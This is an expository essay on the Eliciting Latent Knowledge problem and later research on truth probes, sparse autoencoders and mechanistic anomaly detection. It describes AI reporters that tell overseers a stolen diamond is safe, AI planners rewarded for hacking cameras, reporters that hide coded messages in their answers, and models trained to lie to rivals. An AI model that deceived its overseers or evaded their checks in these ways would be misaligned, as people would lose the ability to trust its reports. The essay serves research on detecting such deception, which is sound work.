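The following scenes are an illustration and do not come from the report. People label the first four for training, and the fifth occurs only after the AI has become more capable.

| Scene | On the pedestal | Predicted video | Direct translator: safe? | Human simulator: safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A trapdoor catches a robber | Diamond | Robber falls, diamond stays | Yes | Yes |
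| A robber takes the diamond | Nothing | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it and tapes a photo over the lens | Nothing | Crooked photo | No | No |
| A robber takes it and the camera plays a recording | Nothing | Diamond | No | Yes |

Both reporters get all four training scenes right. In the fifth, the direct translator finds nothing on the pedestal in the predictor's model. The human simulator reasons as a person would. Suppose that person expects 90% of plans to keep the diamond safe, 9.9% to lose it visibly, and 0.1% to lose it behind a perfect recording. After an ordinary-looking video,

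$$P_H(\text{safe}\mid v,a) = \frac{0.900}{0.900+0.001} \approx 99.9\%$$

so the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. An AI that searches for plans with good reports would again have a reason to hack the camera.

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts the network in many small steps to reduce its errors. Neither reporter makes errors on the training scenes, so the labels don't favour the honest one. Labelling mistakes would make the problem worse. If the fifth scene were in the training data with the label "safe", the human simulator would match all five labels and the direct translator only four. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because the problem arises even without them.

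### From better data to ontology mismatch

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* treats the problem as a game. A *builder* proposes a training method, and a *breaker* describes a possible world in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. One plausible failure, however unlikely, is enough to reject the method. But the failure must be clear-cut, meaning that the question has a plain answer, the predictor has worked it out, and the reporter gives a different one.

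The builder's first idea is to let a person operate the SmartVault and try to fool other people. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws a human could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and exploits flaw 9. An observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. The operator knows what really happened and supplies the label, so a reporter that imitates the observer now gets the answer wrong.

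The breaker replies with a reporter that still uses the human Bayes net but reasons better than any human, checking all 100 flaws. This reporter does as well in training as the direct translator and would fail only later, if the AI exploited some property of transistors that no human understands.

The builder then proposes using AI assistants to help people learn such things. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest. The breaker objects that gradient descent might find a model that predicts how proteins fold with much less computation than it takes to train an AI that can also explain why they fold that way. A solution that needs far more computation than the original AI does not count, because developers would be tempted to do without it.

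The next proposal, *imitative generalization*, uses machine learning to improve the human's own model. It searches through possible changes to that model and looks for the one that would let people make the best predictions, while penalizing changes that people consider improbable. In symbols, it could look for the change $\Delta$ that maximizes

$$\log P_H(\Delta) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i\mid x_i,\Delta)$$

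where $P_H(\Delta)$ is how probable people think the change is, and the sum measures how well someone who had adopted it would predict each outcome $y_i$ from the information $x_i$. People would then label scenes using the improved model.

This works if the new model adds facts about transistors and keeps the variables for diamonds and robbers. The breaker responds with *ontology mismatch*: the best model for prediction may discard all the familiar variables, or keep their names and change their meaning. Someone who adopted that model could predict the video accurately but would no longer know how to say whether there was a diamond in the room, so they would face the same ontological crisis that de Blanc described for an agent.

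Christiano and colleagues do not think this makes the problem hopeless. They compare it to aliens giving us code that simulates our universe, along with a program that turns the simulation into video. Discovering that code through ordinary science might take tens of thousands of years, but people who already had it might need only a few years to find the parts that correspond to everyday objects. The right match might seem obvious once someone found it. To train a reporter, the researchers would still need to describe in enough detail how people would recognize that match.

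"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the term "ontology identification" for the part of ELK in which the AI reasons with a probabilistic model that must be matched to the human one. It describes a mismatch between everyday objects and atoms as a useful example, but says the real difficulty probably won't be so neat. The greater concern is networks whose reasoning has no short explanation at any level.

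### Penalizing the human simulator

If the labels cannot distinguish the two reporters, something else might still steer training towards the direct translator. One option is a *regularizer*, an extra penalty that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

One option is to penalize complexity. The human simulator has to contain the whole human model, whereas the direct translator needs only the definitions that connect the human model's concepts to the predictor's variables. If the human model takes a billion numbers to describe and the translation takes ten million, the penalty favours the translator.

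The counterexample is a bigger predictor, for which the human model stays the same size but the translation may grow. If each new layer between people and the predictor's physics, such as molecules, atoms and fields, makes the translation ten times longer, the translation will take ten billion numbers after three layers and the penalty will favour the simulator. Christiano and colleagues admit that this growth must eventually stop, since the physical world has finite complexity, but they expect other kinds of mismatch to have a similar effect.

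Another option is to penalize computation time. The human simulator has to reason through the human net to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. This penalty could also fail with a big predictor, because looking up the relevant variables among $10^{13}$ could take a long time. But a bigger predictor has also done more of the reasoning in advance, so the direct translator might keep its advantage.

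Whether the direct translator is faster than the human simulator depends on how hard the training scenes are. If the human simulator can reason through all of them with a fixed amount of computation, direct translation will be slower once the predictor is large enough. Some problems, such as working out the original text of an encrypted message, would be far too hard for the human simulator, but they might also be too hard for the direct translator. The training data would need scenes that are hard to judge from the video but easy for a reporter that can look up the answer. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out such a dataset, and they thought this counterexample left more hope than the earlier ones.

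### Narrow questions

Their report has a more modest goal than most earlier work did. *Narrow* ELK covers only questions that people already understand and that would have a clear answer if they knew what had happened. For example, an AI might describe a chair as a constantly changing pattern in fundamental fields, but it should still be able to say that this is the same chair that was there a minute ago. If someone had secretly replaced it with an identical chair, the AI would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it.

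Other questions fall outside the narrow problem. People who explain the flu by *miasma*, or bad air, may ask an AI that knows about viruses whether miasma was present at a party. Their concept is too vague for the question to clearly test the AI's honesty. An AI might build a strawberry atom by atom, and people might disagree about whether the result is a strawberry. Christiano and colleagues would ask how it got there. If people want a strawberry that grew on a plant, learning its unusual history is enough to alert them.

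"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that narrow answers may be enough to use powerful AI safely. People would use them to check that they were alive, unharmed and free to keep learning, and would leave harder questions to their future selves. In the paper's rough proposal, a person chooses which possible future person to trust, perhaps themselves tomorrow. That person chooses another, and so on, until the choice reaches someone wise enough to judge the AI's long-term plans. Like Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal leaves the hardest judgements to people who know more.

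### Is the difference mostly one of framing?

Christiano and colleagues credit MIRI researchers with taking an interest in the problem long before they did. They considered the title "narrow ontology identification" but wanted a title that would mean more to machine-learning researchers. They also describe the pointers problem as essentially equivalent to ontology identification, though with a different focus.

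"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" studies a single model trained by gradient descent, whereas earlier writers studied an agent that changes its model and has to redefine its goal, as in utility rebinding. The paper calls this mostly a difference of framing. That seems right about the translation itself, because the direct translator's $f$ does the same job as de Blanc's map $\phi$ from new states to old ones. But if the predictor later changes how it represents the world, $f$ may stop working and someone will have to retrain the reporter, so the old problem can still recur.

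The new framing also reveals a failure that de Blanc did not discuss. In a note on his method, Christiano and colleagues argue that it would map a state with convincingly hacked sensors, such as the fifth scene in the table above, to the state that the sensors show. Suppose the old model has only two states, "diamond there", in which the camera shows a diamond, and "diamond gone", in which it shows an empty pedestal. The new model adds "diamond gone, recording playing". Matching this state to "diamond gone" predicts the wrong picture with certainty, so the Kullback–Leibler error is infinite. Matching it to "diamond there" predicts the picture perfectly. As long as nothing ever exposes the trick, de Blanc's method therefore gives the new state the same utility as "diamond there", even though the diamond has been stolen.

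Asking only for narrow answers changes more than the framing of the problem. Narrow ELK would have to report that forced grins had not made anyone happier, but it would not have to decide whether carbon-14 counts as diamond, or whether a drug that gives people pleasure without contentment makes them happy. In the last two cases, the goal is unclear even when all the facts are known. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately set aside model splintering, which they describe as in some sense the other half of ontology identification.

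The limit on cost is another substantive change. Yudkowsky had suggested restricting an AI to models written in a readable language. A reader of the ELK report similarly suggested rewarding the AI for having concepts that people could find inside it. The reply was that developers who skipped this step might get a more capable AI, so the predictor has to stay as it is. Another reader asked why this objection did not also apply to regularizers, which push training towards a slower reporter. The answer was that the reporter might cost only about 10% as much to train as the predictor, so doubling the reporter's cost would be affordable.

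The researchers could not tell whether ontology identification was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. A predictor might also contain *learned optimizers*, parts that pursue goals or build further models of their own, and the researchers had only a rough plan for handling these. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK was solvable in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

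### The ELK prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new training methods. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of \$5,000 to \$20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of \$1,000 each, for a total of \$274,000. A winning proposal had to overcome the counterexamples that ARC had already listed. ARC then described new counterexamples to the main families of winning proposals.

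Some proposals rewarded the reporter for giving answers that varied with the predictor's internal state. The human simulator gives the same answer for a safe diamond and a perfectly faked one, so it should earn less reward. But it could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories consistent with the video, and its answers would then vary without becoming more honest. ARC had already listed a similar strategy, so the best of these proposals received only honorable mentions.

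The largest family of winning proposals rewarded answers that were useful to another AI, for example one that had to guess the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could get around this by hiding coded messages in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people could not check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Designers could limit the wording and require consistent answers, so the breaker had to assume that the reporter could still hide a code in a believable story. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption and awarded prizes to the proposals that forced the breaker to make it.

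One winner, Sam Marks, proposed that small changes in the world should lead to small changes in the answers. In one example, a robber raises a screen showing a picture of the room, taking one second on the first attempt and halving the time on each later one. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between two frames of the video. The direct translator answers much as it did for the ninth attempt, while the human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". Penalizing sudden switches should therefore favour honesty.

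Small changes in the world are hard to measure using only the predictor's variables. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, adding the word "not" barely alters the text but greatly changes what it describes, so the direct translator's answers would also change greatly. Finding the right measure of similarity is another version of the translation problem.

ARC was pleased with the number and quality of the entries, though it had already considered most of the general approaches. The contest produced stronger proposals and harder counterexamples, but no method that handled every counterexample.

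### Would a solution prove too much?

Some researchers who responded to ARC's request for feedback suspected that an automatic solution was impossible. They considered a method that learns from an *easy set* of scenes people can judge perfectly. They required the reporter it produces to be *conservative*, meaning it never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and *helpful*, meaning it correctly answers "yes" for at least one scene outside the easy set.

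Anyone with such a method could apply it repeatedly until slight generalization became complete. Suppose the diamond is safe in 500 of 1,000 possible scenes, and people can recognize 100 of those 500. The first reporter identifies at least one more. Adding that scene to the training data and repeating the process would identify all 500 within 400 rounds, provided that each round starts with a predictor that has done the necessary computation.

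The critics found this suspicious because people use their values to extend concepts to strange cases. Their example is a surgical plan that turns a pet dog into its mirror image. Every organ works, but the dog starves because its body can't digest any food on Earth. Mirroring a diamond does no harm. A reporter seems to need information about what people value to classify the change as important for the dog but not for the diamond, and the easy set contains only factual questions. The critics did not formally prove impossibility or show that the repeated process always settles on a final answer.

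One reply was that the reporter does not need an answer for every scene. It could output "ambiguous" in doubtful cases, and the AI could choose plans for which the answer is clear. Another reader objected that the argument begins with scenes in which the question has an objective answer, but draws its surprising conclusion about scenes in which the meaning of the question is in doubt. If the doubtful scenes were included from the start, this reader saw little reason to believe that a helpful and conservative method existed.

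The second reply is convincing as a defence of narrow ELK, which excludes doubtful questions. The critics answered that a reporter would need to understand human values just to detect when a question had become doubtful. The dog example supports them, because "Is the dog healthy?" sounds like a plain question to someone who has never heard of mirror-image molecules. Asking about the dog's history might help, as it did in the strawberry example. A reporter could flag that the dog's body had gone through something unfamiliar, even if it couldn't determine whether that mattered. It would also flag the mirrored diamond, so this caution would mean rejecting some harmless plans.

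### Choosing an interpretation that makes the answers true

Another critic treated ELK as a problem in logic. A logician can make a set of sentences true by choosing what their words refer to. In training, the sentences are the human answers, and the reporter matches their words to the predictor's variables. It could match "diamond" to the predictor's variable for eggs if that made the answers true.

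In the scenes above, "the diamond is on the pedestal" could refer to the contents of the pedestal or to the picture in the video. Both interpretations make all four training answers true. A reporter could also work out what a person would say and then construct an interpretation that makes those answers true. This is always possible in principle, because Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of objects and their properties, has an interpretation that makes them all true.

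The critic accepted that more training examples and penalties for complexity would eliminate many accidental matches, but argued that rewarding true answers would not be enough. People want answers that are true under the intended interpretation, and the labels do not determine which interpretation is intended. The critic suggested training the reporter to imitate experts in *mechanistic interpretability*, who study how a neural network computes its outputs. The experts could also follow the network as it learned. People know what "Neptune" refers to partly because astronomers gave a particular planet that name in 1846, and observing when a network first develops a variable could be equally informative about what the variable refers to.

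Christiano and colleagues had already argued that experts relying on interpretability also need a way to tell whether an interpretation is correct or whether they have invented the structure they were looking for. If someone could write down the tests for this, researchers could use them to train a reporter directly. The critic's proposal therefore changes who supplies the evidence and could use the network's history, but it still needs a criterion for the right translation.

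### From translation to explanation

ARC eventually stopped pursuing most of the approaches in its report. In late 2022, it proposed *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which checks whether a model produces an output for the same reason as in training. This could avoid the translation problem, because people could be suspicious of a picture of a diamond that was predicted for an unfamiliar reason, even if they didn't know which variables represent the diamond.

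The method needs a precise account of what a reason is. ARC hoped to provide one with *heuristic arguments*, which explain a result without fully proving it. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes them as a way to generalize statistical independence. They treat parts of a system as noise, or as unrelated except in ways already known.

For example, suppose that two cameras each show the diamond in 90% of training scenes. If the cameras were independent, both would show the diamond in 81% of scenes. If both show it in 90% of scenes, something must connect them, and the explanation is that they point at the same diamond. When a hacker feeds a recording to both cameras, they still agree, but the diamond is no longer the reason. An anomaly detector should detect this change, but it would not distinguish harmful causes from harmless ones, so a repair to the cameras might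 also set it off.

To use this on a real network, researchers would have to find good explanations automatically. In a discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a defender of the idea compared this search to ordinary training. Training somehow teaches a network when to replace separate facts about falling apples and pears with a general rule, though one might doubt that a network could ever learn this. The defender expected a suitable training objective for explanations to exist too. The comparison makes the idea more plausible but does not identify the objective.

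The Alignment Research Center described its aim in one post as combining mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, which uses proofs to check how a program will behave. It also studied *backdoors*, hidden changes that make a model misbehave when it receives a particular input. In another project, it estimated the probability of very rare outputs. If a model does something once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of catching it. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, reports that methods using the model's internal structure did better than simple random testing.

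ARC then moved to simpler networks with random weights. Its *matching sampling principle* is a conjecture that whenever random testing can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the network's structure can do at least as well. If the conjecture is true, researchers could test whether they understand a network by comparing their predictions of its average output with the results of running it many times.

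A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen since first working there as an intern in 2022. ARC later reported fairly general methods that could compete with random testing on a class of problems involving products of random quantities. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd also launched a contest to improve ARC's estimates for random networks. These networks have not learned anything about diamonds or cameras, so success with them would be only an early step towards explaining a trained predictor.

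By August 2026, ARC had a new executive director who had worked there before. In *Returning to ARC*, the director described a plan to spend the next six months mainly on finding mechanistic explanations of neural networks and using them to detect and correct misalignment, and called it an ambitious bet.

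## Looking for human concepts inside neural networks

While ARC searched for a training method that could not fail, other researchers began experimenting on language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. By 2022 these models had learned enough about the world to make two old questions testable. The first is whether a trained network contains anything that corresponds to a given human concept, which is ontology identification applied to a real network. The second is whether that counterpart, if it exists, stays in the same place when circumstances change. This is closer to de Blanc's problem, because a goal attached to a concept can go wrong if the concept moves.

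Most of the experiments concerned truth. Anyone who could identify which statements a network treats as true would have much of what ELK requires. Truth is also convenient to study because people already know the answers to many questions.

### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers. At each word, every layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called an *activation*. Nobody decides in advance what these numbers represent. To build a probe for truth, a researcher takes four steps:

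1. Collect statements and label each one true or false.
2. Run the model on each statement and record the activation from one layer, usually at the last word.
3. Find the weights that best predict the labels from the activations.
4. Test those weights on new statements.

Most probes are *linear*, which means that they add up the numbers in the activation $\phi$ after multiplying each by a weight:

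$$p = \sigma(\theta\cdot\phi + b)$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. If an activation had only two numbers, $(2, 1)$, and the weights were $(1, -0.5)$ with $b = 0$, the sum would be 1.5 and the probe would give the statement an 82% probability of being true. The language model does not change.

A linear probe is about the simplest reporter one could build, and training one is an attempt to find the direct translator. It has the weakness Christiano and colleagues described, because a probe that tracks what people believe may fit the labels just as well as one that tracks what is true.

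Researchers often grade probes by *AUROC*, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a probe that ranks every pair backwards gives 0.

### Finding truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid using labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It pairs a question such as "Are cats mammals?" with both answers, "Yes" and "No". It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.

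The probe gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training looks for the weights with the smallest average value of

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalizes indecision, because a probe that always answered 0.5 would satisfy the first term. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The best possible answers are 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, so the formula can't determine which end of the scale means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever gave the higher accuracy.

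They tested six models on ten sets of questions, including film reviews, short stories and common-sense reasoning. These averages leave out one model that had already trained on nine of the ten:

| Method | Average accuracy | Typical variation between wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model | 62.8% | 6.9 points |
| Ask the model, then balance its answers | 67.2% | 6.1 points |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 points |
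| Probe trained on labels | 83.7% | 2.4 points |

CCS was almost 13 points more accurate than direct questioning on one model and 2 points less accurate on another. One test put several wrongly answered questions at the start of each prompt. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's answers had got worse while its activations still contained the right ones, which is the situation ELK is about. This evidence comes from only one model, though, and from questions that people could check.

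### Other features that fit

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, argued that CCS does not look for knowledge at all. Their proof is short. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter Q, and let $h$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ has a penalty of

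$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 + \min(h, 1 - h)^2 = 0$$

so it does as well as a perfect truth probe. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe might be unable to express them, or training might never find them.

They therefore examined what CCS learned in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a large language model, questions about film reviews, with the word "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each. CCS could no longer tell positive reviews from negative ones, and in many of the 50 training runs it identified the added word every time. In a more realistic test, the prompt described Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. CCS and two simpler methods that use no labels predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's.

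In the subtlest version, Alice answered questions about a text's topic correctly, except when the text was about a company, where she answered wrongly because she disliked capitalism. She gave no opinion on the final example, but when it was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes still gave the wrong answer she would have given. The simpler methods mostly got the questions about companies right.

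Farquhar and colleagues warn that these probes may not be the small human simulators they resemble. When the prompt includes Alice's opinion, a probe could score just as well by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. A probe trained on labels worked well in all their experiments, so the right answer was in the activations, but the consistency rule failed to pick it out.

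Farquhar and colleagues do not cite de Blanc, but his method had the same weakness, as the example of the coin under the cup showed. Both methods compare only structure, and many things besides truth have the structure that CCS looks for. Burns had suggested that these would be few enough for people to check one by one. Farquhar and colleagues doubted it, since representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet.

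### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Testing probes on false answers requires a model that represents the right answer but gives a wrong one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduced 96 such models, made by training eight language models on each of 12 datasets. The models answer correctly if the prompt mentions Alice and make a systematic mistake if it mentions Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 23 + 45 = 78.

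The main test trains a probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applies it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The probe has to cope with harder questions and false answers at once. Mallen and colleagues measure how much of the gap between Bob's answers and Alice's it closes:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{Bob}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{Alice}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{Bob}}}$$

A probe that followed Bob's mistakes scored 0.53 on average, and one that could use the correct labels for Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best method in the main test scored 0.79, closing 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the questions were no harder than in training, the best method closed 89% of the gap.

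These results depended on the layer. A probe trained on Alice's questions could be detecting the right answer or predicting what the model will say, because for Alice these are the same. Probes in the middle layers usually still gave the right answer for Bob, but those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues recommend using the earliest layer at which a probe performs nearly as well as it does at its best layer.

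CCS did worse with more data. It closed 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on everything, including the hard questions, where a method without labels is supposed to be useful.

This is the best early evidence that a simple reporter can work, though the setting was favourable because the researchers had trained the correct answers into the models and Bob's mistakes followed simple rules. For Bob's questions, the quirky models represent the right answer but output a different one. Similarly, a diamond-making AI could have an excellent concept of diamond but never use it in its plans.

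### Harder tests

Later work mostly made the tests harder. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to repair CCS by sorting the activations into clusters and normalizing each cluster separately, to reduce the influence of features such as Alice's opinion. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) compared methods that use no labels with methods that learn from easy labelled questions, and found none that worked reliably. They also tried the cluster-norm repair and did not think it changed their overall conclusion.

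They first tested the methods with distractions, taking maths problems with one correct and one incorrect solution and adding a remark that a character agreed with one of the solutions. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On a collection of political statements, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning, even when prompted to identify the factually correct ones.

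Distraction is a problem for any concept that is more important to a person than it is prominent in the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gives a deliberately impossible example. Suppose someone likes only poems that mention the sun, and asks a model which of two poems is better. The model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. Checking for consistency can't reveal the person's preference, because it exists only in their head. This is Wentworth's two-party problem, even though the concept is simple enough to explain with one example.

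Canavan and colleagues also tested methods with imbalanced training data, which matters because real failures are rare. The task was to distinguish harmful computer commands from safe ones, given almost no harmful examples. Only one method did well, using a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. Its AUROC was 0.87 on a large model but just 0.67 on a smaller one.

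Their last challenge is the closest to model splintering. They mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no agreed answer. A good method should score the maths solutions very high or very low and the political claims in the middle. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores came from the maths. A method that was equally confident about both would get 50%, and none of the methods without direct labels reached 60%, although some were good at the maths. A person reading these scores would get little warning that a question had stopped making sense. De Blanc's map had the same fault, since it matched every new state to old ones whether or not a good match existed.

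Models may have a less unified representation of truth than early researchers assumed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and found that they usually carried over from one to another. They failed almost completely on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear (AUROC of about 0.55). *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes generalize much less well when a model needs even a few steps to work out whether something is true.

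Some of these failures may come from the probes' training data rather than from the networks. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier linear probes and found that they differed mainly in their training data. Some developers had called their probes deception probes, although the training examples taught them to detect lies. One probe, trained on bare factual statements, could struggle when the same sort of statement appeared in a chat.

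### Does the concept stay put?

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) offers an explanation for below-chance scores on deceptive models that doesn't require the network to have hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The experiments use a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell the bit to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival.

With allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies can't learn from its labels to predict one rather than the other. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so a probe tested on rivals that has an AUROC of $a$ for the truth has $1 - a$ for the required answer.

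Jayabahu used rewards to train the model Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on final-layer activations from cases with allies scored 0.006 at identifying the truth in cases with rivals, which means it ranked them almost perfectly in reverse. A probe trained on both kinds of cases scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore still encoded the truth, but the first probe had learned to detect something else.

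This fits the results with Alice and Bob. In the networks where the ally probe ended up backwards, an ally probe at an earlier layer also scored 1.000, so a truth probe and an output probe again diverged near the end of the network. This reversal did not happen in every network. Two models learned to give every rival the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally probes still scored 0.815 and 0.969.

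Jayabahu also showed that a change in the probe can be mistaken for a change in the network. He gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts without changing its weights. When he trained a new probe for each prompt, the scores with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which made it look as if the network's representation of truth had moved. When he used the same probe for every prompt, they ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. For one prompt, the new probe and the original were both perfect with allies, but with rivals the new one scored 0.080 and the original scored 0.986. Anyone checking whether a concept has moved should therefore keep the original probe as well as training new ones.

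The game is very simple, and Jayabahu treats it cautiously. The prompt contains the secret bit, so the successful probe may just be detecting a copy of it. That probe also had about twice as many training examples as the one that failed. When the model had to infer the fact itself, none of his versions lied reliably. The change he studied is also mild compared with an ontological crisis, because a new system prompt doesn't give a network new concepts.

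### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a concept that someone has thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* produces a list of features without being told what they are. It is a second, smaller network trained on the activations of the first:

1. Researchers record a very large number of activations from one layer.
2. An *encoder* turns each activation $x$ into a much longer list of features $f$, using weights $W$ and constants $b$, and sets all negative values to zero.
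3. A *decoder* tries to rebuild the activation from the features, using weights $D$ and constants $c$.
4. Training adjusts both parts to rebuild $x$ accurately while keeping most features at zero.
5. People or other models look at the texts that switch on a feature most strongly, and give it a name.

In symbols, the features are $f = \max(0, Wx + b)$, and training minimizes

$$\lVert x - (Df + c)\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

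The first term measures the error in rebuilding the activation, and the second penalizes every active feature. An activation of 4,000 numbers might become 60,000 features, with perhaps 50 above zero at a time. If a feature is active almost only for texts about diamonds, researchers might call it the diamond feature.

Unlike Yudkowsky's transparent prior, an autoencoder puts no limits on the network and is meant to produce a readable version of it after training. But the researchers choose the number of features and the penalty $\lambda$, and different choices can give different features. They have no independent list of the network's real concepts to check the features against.

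In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for indirect evidence that autoencoder features match the network's own concepts. They reasoned that if the features do match, probes built on them should do better when data are scarce, labels are wrong, one category is rare, or the test differs from the training examples. Autoencoders at first looked promising for finding misleading patterns and poor-quality data, but simple methods without them got similar results.

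This weakens the case that autoencoder features are the natural units of a network's ontology. It is less relevant to their use for exploration, where researchers have no labels for training a plain probe. For a goal such as making diamonds, a designer would still have to show that the feature named "diamond" covers diamonds in unfamiliar situations, and that the network's plans depend on it.

### Putting activations into words

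Another approach is to read activations as words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a system changes in response to a small change in each input. If $\delta$ is a small change to an activation, the output changes by roughly $J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian.

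The lens averages such effects over many contexts. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that this identifies the concepts an activation is "poised to verbalize", even if the model has not yet put them into words. A probe may detect information that the network never uses, whereas the J-lens is based on how activations affect later output.

The researchers call the activations it picks out the *J-space*. They compare it to the *global workspace* in theories of the human brain, a limited set of contents that a person can report and use in reasoning, while most of the brain's processing stays inaccessible to them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader who can describe an image that comes to mind but not the brain activity that adjusts their posture.

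Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place the reportable part in a band of middle layers in Claude, Anthropic's model. Both neuroscientists helped develop the workspace theory, according to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Anthropic invited their commentary and was still revising its report, partly in response to their questions, while they wrote. Their commentary is expert opinion, not a replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model that anyone can download, and argues that the finding doesn't show whether Claude has experiences.

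The J-lens is attractive for finding concepts because nobody has to label anything or guess what to look for. Its results are words that people already use, which is also a limitation. If a network had a variable with no human name, as in Christiano's case of an AI with no concept of a tree, the lens could at best show some related words. A network can also be ready to output something without representing it as true, so one that was about to output that a stolen diamond is safe might well have "safe" in its J-space. And if most of a network's processing never reaches the workspace, the information that a camera is playing a recording might not reach it either.

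### Matching one network to another

All these methods compare a network with a person. The natural abstraction hypothesis suggests that networks should also resemble one another. The *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* holds that different networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. A reader of *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), a post about natural latents, used this hypothesis to argue that the world's complexity makes two models of it easier to match.

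A small example, not from the post, shows why that could be true. Suppose one network places "tree" and "shrub" 2 units apart, "tree" and "lamp post" 4 apart, and "shrub" and "lamp post" 5 apart. A second network has three unnamed concepts at distances of 2, 4 and 5. Only one way of matching the two sets preserves all the distances, so the unnamed concepts can be identified without labels. If "lamp post" were 4 units from both other concepts in both networks, swapping "tree" and "shrub" would also preserve the distances, so the match would be ambiguous. Each added concept gives more distances to compare, which usually leaves fewer such ambiguities.

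This closely resembles de Blanc's search for a map between two models, though nobody in the discussion mentions him. It uses distances where he used transitions and sensor readings. It also shares his difficulties, since pleasure and contentment might be at nearly the same distances from everything else. Even if two networks matched perfectly, people would still need to connect one of them to what they mean.

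The post criticizes work on natural latents for relying on easy examples, such as gases, dogs and biased coins. It proposes testing the mathematics on a fixed set of examples, from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness. It says a concept "binds to reality" if having it helps an agent recognize new examples and predict their properties. The author hopes that some concepts are so useful that nearly every agent will form them, and expects experiments to settle this eventually.

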